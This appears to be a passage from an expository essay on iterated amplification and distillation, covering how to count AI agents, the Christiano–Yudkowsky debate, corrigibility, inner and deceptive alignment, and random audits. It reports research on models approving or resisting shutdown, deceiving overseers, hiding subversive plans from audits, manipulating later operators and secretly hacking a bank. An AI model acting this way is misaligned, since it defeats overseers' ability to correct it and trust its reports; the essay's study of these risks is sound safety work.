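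Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the thread of a conversation. On this view, H's team contains ten such entities, and each could survive a change of model halfway through its conversation. Beckmann and Butlin also favour counting conversations, but they think a change of model brings a new individual.

The argument rests on how a language model uses its earlier computations. To write each word, the model uses stored results from all the words before it. These results carry much more information than the transcript. When researchers asked Claude for a second line to rhyme with "grab it", its internal state represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line. If the provider switched to another model after "His hunger", the new model would have to build its own internal state from the text, and it might finish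 the line with "habit" instead. If the same model continued on another server, it would rebuild almost exactly the same state, including the plan to write "rabbit".

Such connections exist within a conversation but not between the ten copies. One copy learns what another has found only if someone, usually H, passes it on. This is a good reason to count them as ten agents.

There is also a case for counting personas. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and researchers have traced this to a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to an "evil" persona. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that some personas are stable enough to help distinguish individuals, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. If we count personas across conversations, all ten copies are one individual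 when they play the same helpful assistant. If someone tricks one copy into playing a villain, there are two individuals, even though the copies still have the same weights.

### Are successive models stages of one agent?

Applied strictly, the weights criterion makes every model a new individual, and it makes the X of the 2018 experiments a new individual after every training update. The members of X's team ran on an average of X's recent weights, so they weren't exact copies of it.

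Many philosophers think that a person persists through connections between memories, beliefs, desires and character. A[1] may inherit abilities and perhaps a character from the team that included A[0]. But if it learned only from questions and final answers, it has no memory of the conversations that produced them. In this respect it is more like a pupil of A[0] than a later stage of A[0]. The case for one continuing agent is stronger if we count the whole model family, but then that agent would survive any change as long as some member of the family remained.

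| What counts as one individual | Ten copies of A[1] | A[0], A[1] and A[2] |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 | 3 |
| A conversation with one model | 10 | At least 3 |
| A conversation, whichever model runs it | 10 | 1, if they take over the same conversation in turn |
| A character across one model's conversations | 1, if all play the same assistant | At least 3 |
| A model family | 1 | 1 |

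A model's concept of itself can also affect its behaviour. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five language models on dialogues that defined "I" as the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences, depending on the version. The dialogues did not specify what a model should want or do.

Before this training, the models accepted that an identical deployment was "me" in fewer than 1% of their answers. Afterwards, the share was 70% for models that identified with their weights, 83% for those that identified with their preferences, and 0% for those that identified with the running process. Models that identified with their weights approved a plan to shut them down and give their work to a substitute 74% of the time if the substitute was identical and 18% if it was unrelated. For models that identified with the running process,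 the rates were 11% and 5%, respectively.

In iterated amplification, models would often face situations like these, because many copies of each model work together and then help train their replacement. Hao and Ho also asked the models how to set up a more capable successor. The original models chose to have it follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time.

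These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and no model copied itself or trained anything. Still, designers can't avoid the issue by leaving "I" undefined, since Hao and Ho expect models to pick up some idea of themselves from the rest of their training.

### If "agent" is only a label

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay about Dennett's view, recommends that people in AI safety ask how much sense it makes to treat a particular system as an agent, given the information they have, instead of debating whether the systems we build will be agents. On a simple version of this view, "agent" is a label for whatever unit lets us predict best, and there is no further fact about whether ten copies are one agent or ten.

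There are good reasons to accept this reply. To predict what one copy will say about the client's budget, we need to know which documents it has read, so it makes sense to count each conversation as a separate agent. But we can predict whether it will fall for a certain trick by trying the trick on another copy, so for that purpose it makes sense to count all copies with the same weights as one agent. Neither way of counting has to be the true one. Even the ideal limit, HCH, which nobody will ever run, can be called an agent if that helps someone predict a model that approximates it.

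But the label that best predicts behaviour in testing may not do so afterwards. "It does what H wants" and "it does what H will approve of" give the same predictions until the model can make a mistake that H wouldn't notice. How we use the word "agent" doesn't settle whether the model will then hide the mistake.

Leaving something outside the boundary can also lead to a wrong conclusion about safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing users towards extreme views. The system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks. A diagram of the finished system suggests that it has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But designers would probably build the user model from data on how past users reacted to recommendations. If those users clicked more as their views became more extreme, the system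 could still learn to push people towards extreme views. The same could happen with a reward model trained on judgements by people whom earlier assistants had influenced.

Operators also need to know what to change to get rid of bad behaviour. If they end one conversation, the other nine copies keep running. If they delete the weights of A[5], the behaviour may already have passed to A[6]. If H's way of dividing up questions caused the problem, a new model trained from scratch with the same H may well develop it again.

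## Is a system built from aligned parts itself aligned?

The way H divides up questions can cause bad behaviour even when H and every copy mean well. Christiano's argument by induction fails if this happens, because its first claim is that a team made of an aligned person and aligned copies is itself aligned. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed this claim in a long critique, and Christiano answered it point by point.

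### The man who can't order his own dinner

Yudkowsky borrowed the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and answers notes in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. Chinese speakers find his replies perfectly sensible. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, since the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Similarly, a system may not be aligned even if its parts are.

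Suppose someone asks the room, in Chinese, what it would like for dinner. The man may hate fish, but if the rules lead to an order for fish, he will write one, because he doesn't know that anyone has mentioned dinner. His good intentions can't affect the replies either. Even if he were allowed to write a different symbol whenever his conscience told him to, he wouldn't know when he should. In Yudkowsky's view, an agent's alignment applies only to what the agent understands.

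Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a version of amplification in which people each worked for a single day, passed messages to one another and never saw the whole problem. Yudkowsky asked how such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each started the day knowing arithmetic and was bright enough to reach algebra by the evening. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives (how quickly the slope of the error changes) without working out the enormous table that contains them all. People without calculus can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky doubts that any such picture would let them design something with this method. The only way he can see for them to succeed is to carry out, step by step, a program that understands calculus when they don't. The program's aims would then determine what happens, and the workers couldn't tell whether it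 was using the method for good or evil.

He was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, who would have time to learn calculus and understand what they were doing. But training needs many recorded examples of people's work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that he had never assumed aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. His plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat the process.

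On this view, the room's safety depends much more on what the rules do than on whether the man inside is kind. His ignorance is harmless if the rules have him look up train times and arrange them in a timetable, but the room is dangerous if they have him try out thousands of replies and choose the one that will get the most money out of the reader.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that the argument needs a further premise besides the alignment of the parts. Christiano accepts that aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimisation, and says that the scheme would then leave the original problem unsolved. They disagree about whether anyone can supply the further premise, and Christiano attributed this to a disagreement about whether cognitive work can be decomposed. He expects that hard thinking can be split into steps that people understand well enough to keep harmful optimisation out. Yudkowsky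 thinks that much of human intelligence lies in processes we can't put into words. A person who can discuss Go but can't get better by playing it lacks part of general intelligence, and nobody can check "develop a feel for Go" line by line, the way they could check an argument.

Yudkowsky later added that anyone who knew which properties of single steps add up to an aligned, intelligent whole could build an aligned AI directly. He compared the scheme to making an aeroplane by joining many birds together. Christiano conceded that a safe method of amplification could probably also yield a safe AI without the loop, but he said it would take a great deal of computing power. AlphaGo Zero's designers similarly needed a search that would play perfect Go with unlimited computing power, and they still needed training to make it practical with limited computing power.

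The Chinese Room refutes an inference Christiano doesn't make. To refute his plan, Yudkowsky would have to show that every team capable of very hard work must work blindly. The puzzle about Hessian-free optimisation shows only that Yudkowsky can't see how a team could do such work any other way. Christiano hasn't shown how it could, either. He proposed that he and Yudkowsky look for simple tasks on which their expectations differed and test whether people could do them in pieces.

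### More views and no more money

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example in which a team defeats its operator's purpose even though nobody runs a program they don't understand. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, and another group does so by counting every view three times.

Suppose the site gets 100 million views a day and earns a fifth of a cent from each, which comes to $200,000. The planners notice, correctly, that revenue has always risen with views, and they ask the engineers to double the views. The engineers don't know why anyone wants this, and the quickest way they find is to change the software that counts views. The next day the counter shows 300 million views, and the site still earns $200,000.

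The planners gave reasonable advice, and the engineers carried out the request well. Less able engineers might only have thought of recommending better videos, which would have helped. Searching hard for anything that raises a number is the kind of optimisation Christiano wants to keep out, and it got in here because the reason for the request did not reach the engineers.

The obvious remedy is to pass on the reason for each instruction. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong doubts that this can work in general. He imagines an agent ordered to drive a good person to an important meeting. Whether it may run over a pigeon on the way depends on whether the bird is a common pigeon in a city with too many of them or the last male passenger pigeon. The agent needs either the full context or instructions that cover every trade-off it might meet. Sending every agent the full context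 defeats the purpose of dividing up the work, and Armstrong thinks that writing complete instructions for anything complicated is as hard as the whole problem of building a friendly AI.

The wording of a subquestion can also introduce harmful optimisation. Christiano discusses a case of this with Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, in the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). H wants to know what to do for a user and asks two things:

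1. What does the user want?
2. What behaviour is best according to those values?

These two innocent-sounding questions can together produce a plan that works against the user. Suppose the answer to the first is slightly wrong and leaves out how much she values her privacy. Whoever answers the second treats the list of values as final, and by that list there is no point in checking with her. If she is likely to object, the best plan may include preventing her from doing so. Christiano would have H ask instead, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is this, what should I do?" This gives the copy a reason to find out more, and to notice that something is wrong with a plan that takes away the user's power to stop it. He would apply the same care to trivial requests, so a copy looking for the fastest way to make toast should consider the drawbacks of each method as it goes.

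H could easily get this wrong. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois, one of the three winners, pointed out that the most tempting way to amplify is to ask repeatedly what an action would lead to and how good that would be. This is a search, and it fails if H misjudges some of the outcomes. Langlois didn't think anyone could write down rules that would prevent such mistakes. Christiano agreed that H needs more than good sense and has to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He was counting on further theoretical work to explain this.

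### Voting against rare failures

Even a team that asks the right questions may have a member who occasionally goes wrong. Christiano imagines that, on one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If a million copies of him worked together, at least one would feel it on about two days out of three.

Reliability amplification is his name for combining agents that usually behave well into a group that does so more consistently. In Zhu's FAQ, the agents answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If three of them vote, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

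0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90%. Five votes give 94%, and eleven give 99%.

But copies of one model share their weights and tend to find the same questions difficult. Suppose each copy is always right on the same two thirds of the questions, but right only 40% of the time on the remaining third, which are misleading. Each copy still scores 80% overall, but voting now makes the group less accurate than a single copy.

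| Number of votes | Every question equally hard | One third of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 78% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% |

On a misleading question, most copies are wrong, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With enough votes, the group would get every misleading question wrong and score 67% overall.

Even with independent errors, voting has to remove failures faster than teamwork adds them. Suppose each model goes wrong with a small probability ε, and a team of ten goes wrong if any member does, so its failure rate is nearly 10ε. If three such teams vote, the majority goes wrong about

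3 × (10ε)² = 300ε²

of the time. Starting from a failure rate of 1%, one round of this raises it to 3%, and later rounds make it worse. Starting from 0.1%, one round lowers it to 0.03%. The dividing line is at one failure in 300. So the designers need a fairly reliable model before they start, and after that the process can improve it.

Voting would also be harder for real teams than this suggests. Three honest copies may write three good but different plans, so they have to discuss the plans and agree on one, which leaves less time for the work. If one member is hostile and much cleverer than the others, it may persuade them during the discussion. Christiano therefore assumes that the members have roughly equal abilities.

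### An argument that works on every copy

Voting doesn't help against an input that corrupts every copy that reads it. If an argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the project, it would persuade ten copies just as well. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and he uses the term "security amplification" for the task of making a group harder to attack than its members.

He hoped to achieve it by never letting a copy see a whole input. Suppose that the words "not playing solitaire" would make any copy fail. One copy could read "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire". Other copies could then work out the meaning by questioning these three, without ever putting the phrase together. No copy would have to recognise the phrase as dangerous. Christiano calls this approach meta-execution.

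It can protect the team only if the pieces really are simpler than the whole. To make this precise, Christiano imagined a person who thinks up questions at random. Half the time, the person does this by thinking of a larger question and picking one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of arriving at question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so the questions that are least likely to occur to anyone are the most complex. "When did this happen?" comes up when someone wonders whether an event caused the Great Depression, whether it was a result of the Spanish flu, and in thousands of other cases. Its probability is at least 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all these larger questions. If N is 16, the subquestion is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question accounts for less than 1/32 of the combined probability. In other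 words, the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. Christiano was sure that better definitions were possible, but the idea shows what security would cost. Subquestions are safer when they reveal less about their purpose, and the YouTube engineers went wrong because they didn't know the purpose of theirs.

Langlois won his prize for a different objection. A team of copies with a limited view can together run any computer program, much as the people in HCH can. Some input might therefore lead the team to run a program chosen by an attacker, even though no member sees anything harmful. Hackers already do something similar in return-oriented programming, where an attacker who can't add code to a program makes it run fragments of its own code in a new order. William Saunders, a researcher who also won a prize, added that a team whose members each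 see very little may find it harder to notice such an attack. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### Passing on caution

Suppose a manager asks a well-meaning assistant to check that everything is going to plan, the assistant asks another, and so on through a hundred assistants. If each passes on 99% of what the manager cares about, the last will have only 37% of it. Zhu's FAQ says that this sort of distortion is to be expected, and that Christiano's induction is therefore meant to preserve something closer to alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. This is what Christiano usually means by corrigibility.

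A cautious assistant asks when in doubt, so it can undo some of the distortion it receives. Suppose each assistant still adds errors amounting to 1% of the original instructions, but then corrects half of all the errors, including its own. The total passed on never rises above 1%, because at that level each assistant removes as much as it adds. But this works only if every assistant checks as well as the one before. If caution also fades along the chain, errors will build up again.

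Christiano thinks caution will last because he expects corrigibility to have a simple core that people can teach to an AI, and he expects a somewhat corrigible agent to want to become more corrigible. Wei Dai explained the appeal of corrigibility in a comment on Armstrong's critique. An AI with slightly wrong values has a motive to stop people from correcting it, but it seems that an error in corrigibility would have to be larger to produce that motive. He warned that this apparent advantage might be an illusion.

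Christiano's intuition is that a corrigible AI is also aligned, but an aligned AI may not be corrigible. For example, an AI that pursued someone's long-term interests might take away their power for a while to work faster, and he would call it aligned but not corrigible. He told Wei Dai that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". Wei Dai took him to mean that amplification doesn't preserve alignment alone, but might preserve alignment plus some unknown X. Christiano replied that one could either add such an X to the property being preserved or change how the team of agents works.

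Yudkowsky thinks deference is unnatural for an intelligent mind to keep up. He compares it to believing that 51 is a prime number. A brilliant mind could always believe this and be right about everything else, but nearly everything it learned would push it towards noticing that 51 is 3 × 17. He expects an AI trained to defer to people who think very differently from it would come under similar pressure as it grew more intelligent. Christiano thinks the harder problem is combining agents without introducing new harmful optimisation, and he would be glad if that were their entire disagreement.

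Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms, says this is because Harms thinks any wider preferences about the world, even ones we agree with, would become distorted as an AI repeatedly improved itself.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines the property more precisely for a single agent. A goal is corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. He proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. The agent predicts the reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goals at no cost. If it chooses by these predictions, it gains nothing by actually preventing the changes. This could improve the individual parts of a team, but the YouTube engineers still tripled the count even though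 they wouldn't have resisted correction.

### Overseers who see two words at a time

The trade-off between context and security led to two quite different pictures of what H does. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls them high and low bandwidth oversight. A high bandwidth overseer is a person who reads as much of the task as they can in fifteen minutes to a day. A low bandwidth overseer is allowed to see only inputs from a fixed, finite list, and passes everything else to other copies unread.

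Christiano guessed that a careful person could safely handle 10⁸ different inputs, but that 10³⁰ would probably include an attack. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases. Saunders estimates that at the upper end of that range, the overseer could see about seven words, or a picture made of 24 grey pixels.

Saunders points out that designers could replace a low-bandwidth overseer with a lookup table. They could show a person every input on the list and record each response, after which they would no longer need the person. At 30 seconds per input, 10⁸ inputs would take about 830,000 hours, so some 400 people could finish the table in a year. Any reason to doubt that a team of lookup tables could do a task is therefore also a reason to doubt that a team of low-bandwidth overseers could.

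A lookup table doesn't try to help anyone, so it's hard to say where the good intentions are in such a team. The people who filled in the table had them, but they wrote each response without knowing which task it would serve. For example, the response to "How can we increase this number?" might be to ask what the number is for. A team working to increase views would then ask about revenue, and the entry would protect the operator in cases its writer never imagined. If the writer didn't think to include that question, nobody in the running system can make up for it. The good intentions have to be in how the entries work together, which a writer can't see by looking at one entry at a time.

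This is the Chinese Room without the man. Yudkowsky could say that it proves his point, since the room works just as well with nobody there to care. Christiano can accept it too, because he needs the entries to produce no harmful optimisation however they combine, and he never relied on the man's kindness. By some of the earlier tests for agency, the team as a whole might still have aims, even though no entry in the table has any.

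Wei Dai asked why such a scheme would need people. If they have to learn a procedure for modelling the user and then carry it out in tiny steps, he argued, they are acting as "human transistors", and a programmer could write the procedure directly. Christiano replied that the procedure might be far too slow to run as written, and that amplification and distillation could make it fast enough to compete with other AI. He added that people's responses to even very small inputs can express much more than hand-written rules, but he considered speed the more important reason.

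Saunders warns readers not to assume that one system can have the advantages of both high and low bandwidth oversight. High bandwidth oversight resembles a team of people who read documents and discuss them. Such a team is easy to imagine and would bring common sense to its work, but if one member is corrupted, the corruption can spread. Christiano thought the low bandwidth version was the most likely to stay secure as it grew. Saunders describes that version as people working out how to reason explicitly and an AI learning from the result, which is quite different from an AI learning to reason as people do. Understanding this made him more nervous about the scheme.

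A commenter under his post suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth team designs the table for a low-bandwidth one. A corrupted first team might hide an attack in the table, which could also corrupt whoever checked it. But the first team would only have to design the table, so it could be much smaller. A team that made 10¹⁵ calls might avoid an attack that one making 10²⁰ calls would almost certainly encounter.

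### What a small piece leaves out

Wei Dai doubts that low-bandwidth overseers could be corrigible at all, and his argument won the largest share of Christiano's prize. He compares knowing how to be helpful to knowing how to translate. Good translators know more than they can explain, and they can use this knowledge only when they read whole sentences. If they see one word at a time, they can only look words up in a dictionary. Similarly, when Wei Dai helps someone, he builds up a picture of the person, works out what the request means, and weighs it against their values and the need to keep them in control. He can't explain how he does most of this. He thinks overseers who saw only fragments would take requests literally and wouldn't notice when they were ambiguous.

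Christiano had already accepted that using small pieces would make the system lose some abilities, and suggested it could regain them by learning from outside sources, such as human translators. Wei Dai replied that this would bring back the same dilemma, since large pieces taken from people may contain an attack and small ones miss what those people know.

One of Christiano's examples shows how much depends on the meaning of "corrigible". A user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano calls this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI had kept the hacking secret to avoid being corrected. He hopes to start with a core of simple reasoning that is never incorrigible, and expects the system to make fewer mistakes of competence as it grows. He says he has no hope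 of finding a core that understands people well from the start.

This position is consistent, but it guarantees less than many people would expect from an aligned AI. Wei Dai argued that until such a system had learned to understand its users, it would either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that it would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He called Wei Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive.

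### Aligned for which task?

Armstrong thinks the idea of preserving alignment is confused, because agents are almost never aligned without conditions. A spam filter, for example, serves its users well as long as it can't affect which messages people send. He writes T[n] for the tasks that A[n] performs and P[n] for the policies it can choose from. Designers may well be able to ensure that A[n+1] behaves as well as A[n] did on T[n] when it can choose only from P[n]. But they want to give A[n+1] harder tasks and more power, so they need it to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which the earlier guarantee doesn't cover.

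For example, an assistant that only drafts emails can't do much harm by aiming for quick replies. Its successor drafts just as well but can also send emails, and it might find that threats get the quickest replies. Wei Dai's comment on corrigibility is the best available answer to this problem. A disposition to help the user and keep the user in control isn't tied to email, so it is more likely to survive a change of task than a list of good drafting habits. Whether it does survive depends on whether the successor can recognise new ways the user could lose control.

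Wei Dai added that the scheme needs H to be trying to be corrigible, and Armstrong describes how a well-meaning H might not be. He imagines being H in an early round. He trusts the copies he works with, but not the people who will be H in later rounds, when the system is more powerful. So he asks his copies to find the words that will steer those people in what he considers the right direction, and to work out which tasks to hurry and which to delay. The next model then learns from a team practising manipulation. Armstrong says H needn't be selfish or evil to do this, and might even believe it was moral.

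## Can the distilled model acquire aims that the amplified system lacks?

Even if H and the copies never manipulate anyone, the model they train may not share their good intentions. Training changes the model's weights based on its outputs, until it gives the team's answer, or a highly rated one, to the questions it sees. Many different aims could lead a model to give those answers, which casts doubt on Christiano's second claim, that distillation preserves alignment.

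Suppose the team books flights for hundreds of clients and always picks the cheapest refundable ticket, because that is what all of these clients want. A model that learns to book the same tickets might be predicting what the team would do, trying to give clients what they want, or only trying to save money. It might also have some unrelated aim, and have worked out that it should book whatever the team would book until training is over. All four models get a perfect score, but they can act differently when a client has to be at a funeral by noon and the cheapest flight lands at three. The first two pay for an earlier flight and the third doesn't. The fourth does whatever serves its own aim, if it thinks nobody is checking.

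The distilled model could acquire aims that the amplified system lacks, which is the problem of inner alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a trained model may itself be an optimiser, and its objective may then differ from the loss it was trained on. The paper calls the worst case deceptive alignment. Even in ordinary distillation, a student model can do well on new problems and still differ substantially from its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that compressing a model can change its social biases in ways that standard performance tests don't reveal.

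### Imitation and approval

When the model is trained by imitation, the loss measures how far its answer is from the team's. The team gives the best answer it can and never judges what the model's own answer would achieve, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing the team's judgement. When the model is trained on approval, the team rates its answers, and training reinforces the answers that get high ratings, including any that exploit the team's mistakes.

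Suppose one in every thousand possible answers is a bad one that the team hugely overrates. A model that imitates the team will rarely give such an answer, because the team rarely would. But a model that generates 1,000 answers at random and gives the one with the highest expected rating has a 63% chance of generating at least one overrated answer. With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99%.

Hubinger warns that approval directly rewards a model for fooling H, which could make the model more deceptive and more likely to hide facts or obscure its own workings when the team inspects it. But he also says that a model that has learned to give H more helpful information could make the team a better overseer.

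Yudkowsky described a related problem in his critique of Christiano's plan. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Designers who reward solved cubes may therefore get unwanted behaviour as well. Christiano replied that such training optimises only for solved cubes but is liable to produce a model with some further aim, and that the programs this model writes would then both solve the cube and serve that aim.

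Language-model developers now often use a method that combines imitation and approval. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher says how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word). Training then makes the student more likely to write what the teacher finds likely. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that this amounts to giving the student a reward of

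r(h, a) = log π(a | h)

for each token, where π(a | h) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *a* after the text *h*, plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The teacher is therefore a judge as well as a model to copy, and a student may find text that the teacher would rate highly but hardly ever write.

This happened when a model with 4 billion parameters taught one with 1.7 billion to solve mathematics problems.

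| | Correct answers | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) attributes this to repetition. Once a text starts repeating itself, the teacher also assigns high probability to more repetition, so the two models seem to agree. In one test, sixteen repetitions made the measured disagreement between student and teacher 63 times smaller.

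The student thus acquired a habit of repetition that its teacher lacked. The mechanism is close to the one Hubinger fears in approval-based training, although repetition isn't an aim and the teacher here was one fixed model instead of a team. The habit was also fairly easy to correct, as leaving out answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. The method worked well with two other teachers, and Cui and colleagues found no problem that these students could solve only after training, given enough attempts. Their results suggest that this kind of training mostly strengthens what the student already does occasionally. The repetition fits this too, because the student showed some of it from the start.

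Pure imitation has a milder version of the problem. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on the output of a larger model, the oracle, which stood in for the right answers, and then trained a student to match the teacher. When they trained the student on the same 200,000 teacher summaries for up to 50 passes, it kept getting closer to the teacher, even on texts it hadn't seen, but after a while it began to move away from the oracle. This did not happen when the researchers generated new summaries for each pass or stopped after one to three passes. It was worse when the summaries covered fewer texts.

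In iterated amplification, the teacher is the team and the oracle is what the operator really wants, which nobody can measure directly. But Tiapkin and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require measuring the oracle. When training goes well, the distance to the teacher falls along a regular curve, and it departs from that curve when the trouble starts. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 program used each example only about ten times before dropping it and kept adding new ones, which should help.

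### How exact does the copy have to be?

Yudkowsky found exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's plan. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and would hide something in a program only if the person would.

He doubted that anyone could make such a copy in time, because it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outdo them. It would be harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from the master Shusaku's than to build one that could beat him. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would probably have to be cleverer than the person, and its designers would have to trust it before they had a method for making AI trustworthy.

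If the copy is inexact, its safety depends on what kind of mistakes it makes. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower. He would not be comfortable with a copy that merely passed for human in conversation, because it could do any harmful thing that people can't detect. The first round produces copies of people, but later rounds produce copies of teams made of earlier copies, so good intentions would have to persist through a series of inexact copies.

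To test for honesty, Christiano had once suggested training perhaps a million different predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one was honest, and asking a real person whenever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that a dishonest predictor could give a harmful message a tiny extra probability and lose almost nothing on any one test. He estimated that exposing such predictors would take millions of tests, each requiring a day of someone's work. Christiano thought a small number of tests per bad predictor might be enough. But by then he had lost faith in training so many predictors at once, and was more hopeful about looking inside a single model.

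He agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem of hidden extras, but he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and had never relied on it. His approach allowed his imitations to "mess up all over the place", as long as they weren't searching for anything harmful.

Christiano relied on two other methods to keep harmful aims out. The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer can see how the model arrived at an action and so can recognise harmful side effects. For instance, the model might share weights with a second model that explains its decisions. The second is training for the worst case, in which designers look for situations where the model would do something terrible, or try to prove or understand why there are none. Christiano thought both would be hard to achieve, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach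 was doomed.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives imitation an even smaller role, mainly to get the new model started. Most of the guarantee of alignment is supposed to come from training on approval, including approval of how the model explains its reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to fool its judges, so the plan needs a way to control that risk.

### Random audits

The FAQ's answer relies on "two steps forward and one step back", the arrangement that keeps each new model weaker than the team that trains it. The team should be able to understand any plan the model makes, but checking every plan thoroughly would take too much work. So the team picks a few plans at random, questions the model about them in as much detail as it likes, and heavily penalises subversive plans and explanations that don't hold up. The FAQ compares this to a tax audit where the penalty is so terrible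 that nobody would risk cheating, even with a 99% chance of getting away with it.

We can work out how large the penalty has to be. Suppose the team audits one action in a hundred and recognises 90% of the subversive plans that it audits. A subversive plan then has a 0.9% chance of discovery. If the model gains 1 when it succeeds and loses P when the team catches it, subversion doesn't pay as long as

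0.009 × P > 0.991 × 1,

which means that P has to be more than about 110. If the team recognises only 9% of subversive plans, P has to be more than about 1,100. If it recognises none, no penalty is large enough.

So the audit requires explanations that reveal what the model was really thinking. The FAQ admits that this is not guaranteed. It says honesty will probably be the easiest way to get through detailed questioning, as it is for a company whose accounts have to add up. But it also says that how to describe any kind of thinking in understandable terms is a major open problem.

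The team also has to remain stronger than the model. Hubinger points out that the model may become stronger than the team it imitates if it finds a much more efficient way to do the same work, and that the approach takes too many resources to be competitive unless this happens. Transcripts of the team's work would not help an auditor follow the model's way of working, because distillation doesn't preserve the team's. Even a stronger team could fail to detect deception if deception is easier to hide than to find.

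Most of the auditors are copies of the previous model, so they have to be honest too. If A[4] is already deceptive, the copies of A[4] that inspect A[5] may help A[5] hide. The argument therefore has to work in every round, and audits that start late could be useless.

The comparison with tax evasion also assumes that the model thinks ahead. The threat of an audit can restrain only a model that cares about what will happen to it later. A model that just predicts the team's next answer doesn't consider the risk of a penalty, so the threat wouldn't affect it, though an actual penalty would still change its weights. The deterrent therefore works best on the kind of model designers least want. Such a model might also realise that the audits will stop, because a customer who buys A[10] gets the network without the team that could penalise it.

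Finally, a model could do harm with reasoning that passes every audit. The FAQ describes an assistant that, without meaning to manipulate anyone, leads its operator to a drastic and terrible conclusion through steps the operator approves of. It treats this problem as potentially severe but not fatal to the plan, because a very clever human assistant could do the same.

### Does the model predict the team or share its goal?

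Hubinger suggests that the team could check for a simpler property that rules out deception, instead of looking for deception directly. His main candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer HCH would give, and not by the answer's consequences, so it has nothing to gain later by deceiving anyone now. It would have to stop being myopic before it could become deceptive, so the team could prevent deception if they noticed the loss of myopia.

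Training a model on one answer at a time, known as myopic training, doesn't necessarily produce a myopic model. Suppose the team is trying to save a client's company from bankruptcy. To give the team's answers, the model has to work out how to save the company, much as the team does. A model that thinks "I'll answer as the team would, so how would it save the company?" gives the same answers as one that thinks "I'll save the company", so critics of Hubinger's view asked why training would produce the first and not the second.

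The two models might act differently a month later, when the client decides to close the company after all and asks for help. The team wanted to save the company only because the client did, so a model that predicts what the team would do will help close it. But a model that has made the company's survival its own goal has a reason to hide the cheapest way to close it. That model learned too narrow a goal from a team whose aims were good.

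In another of Hubinger's examples, an imitator that cares about its future loss might give simpler and less useful answers, so that the people who consult it become easier to predict in later training. A myopic imitator would give the team's answer even if this made its own task harder.

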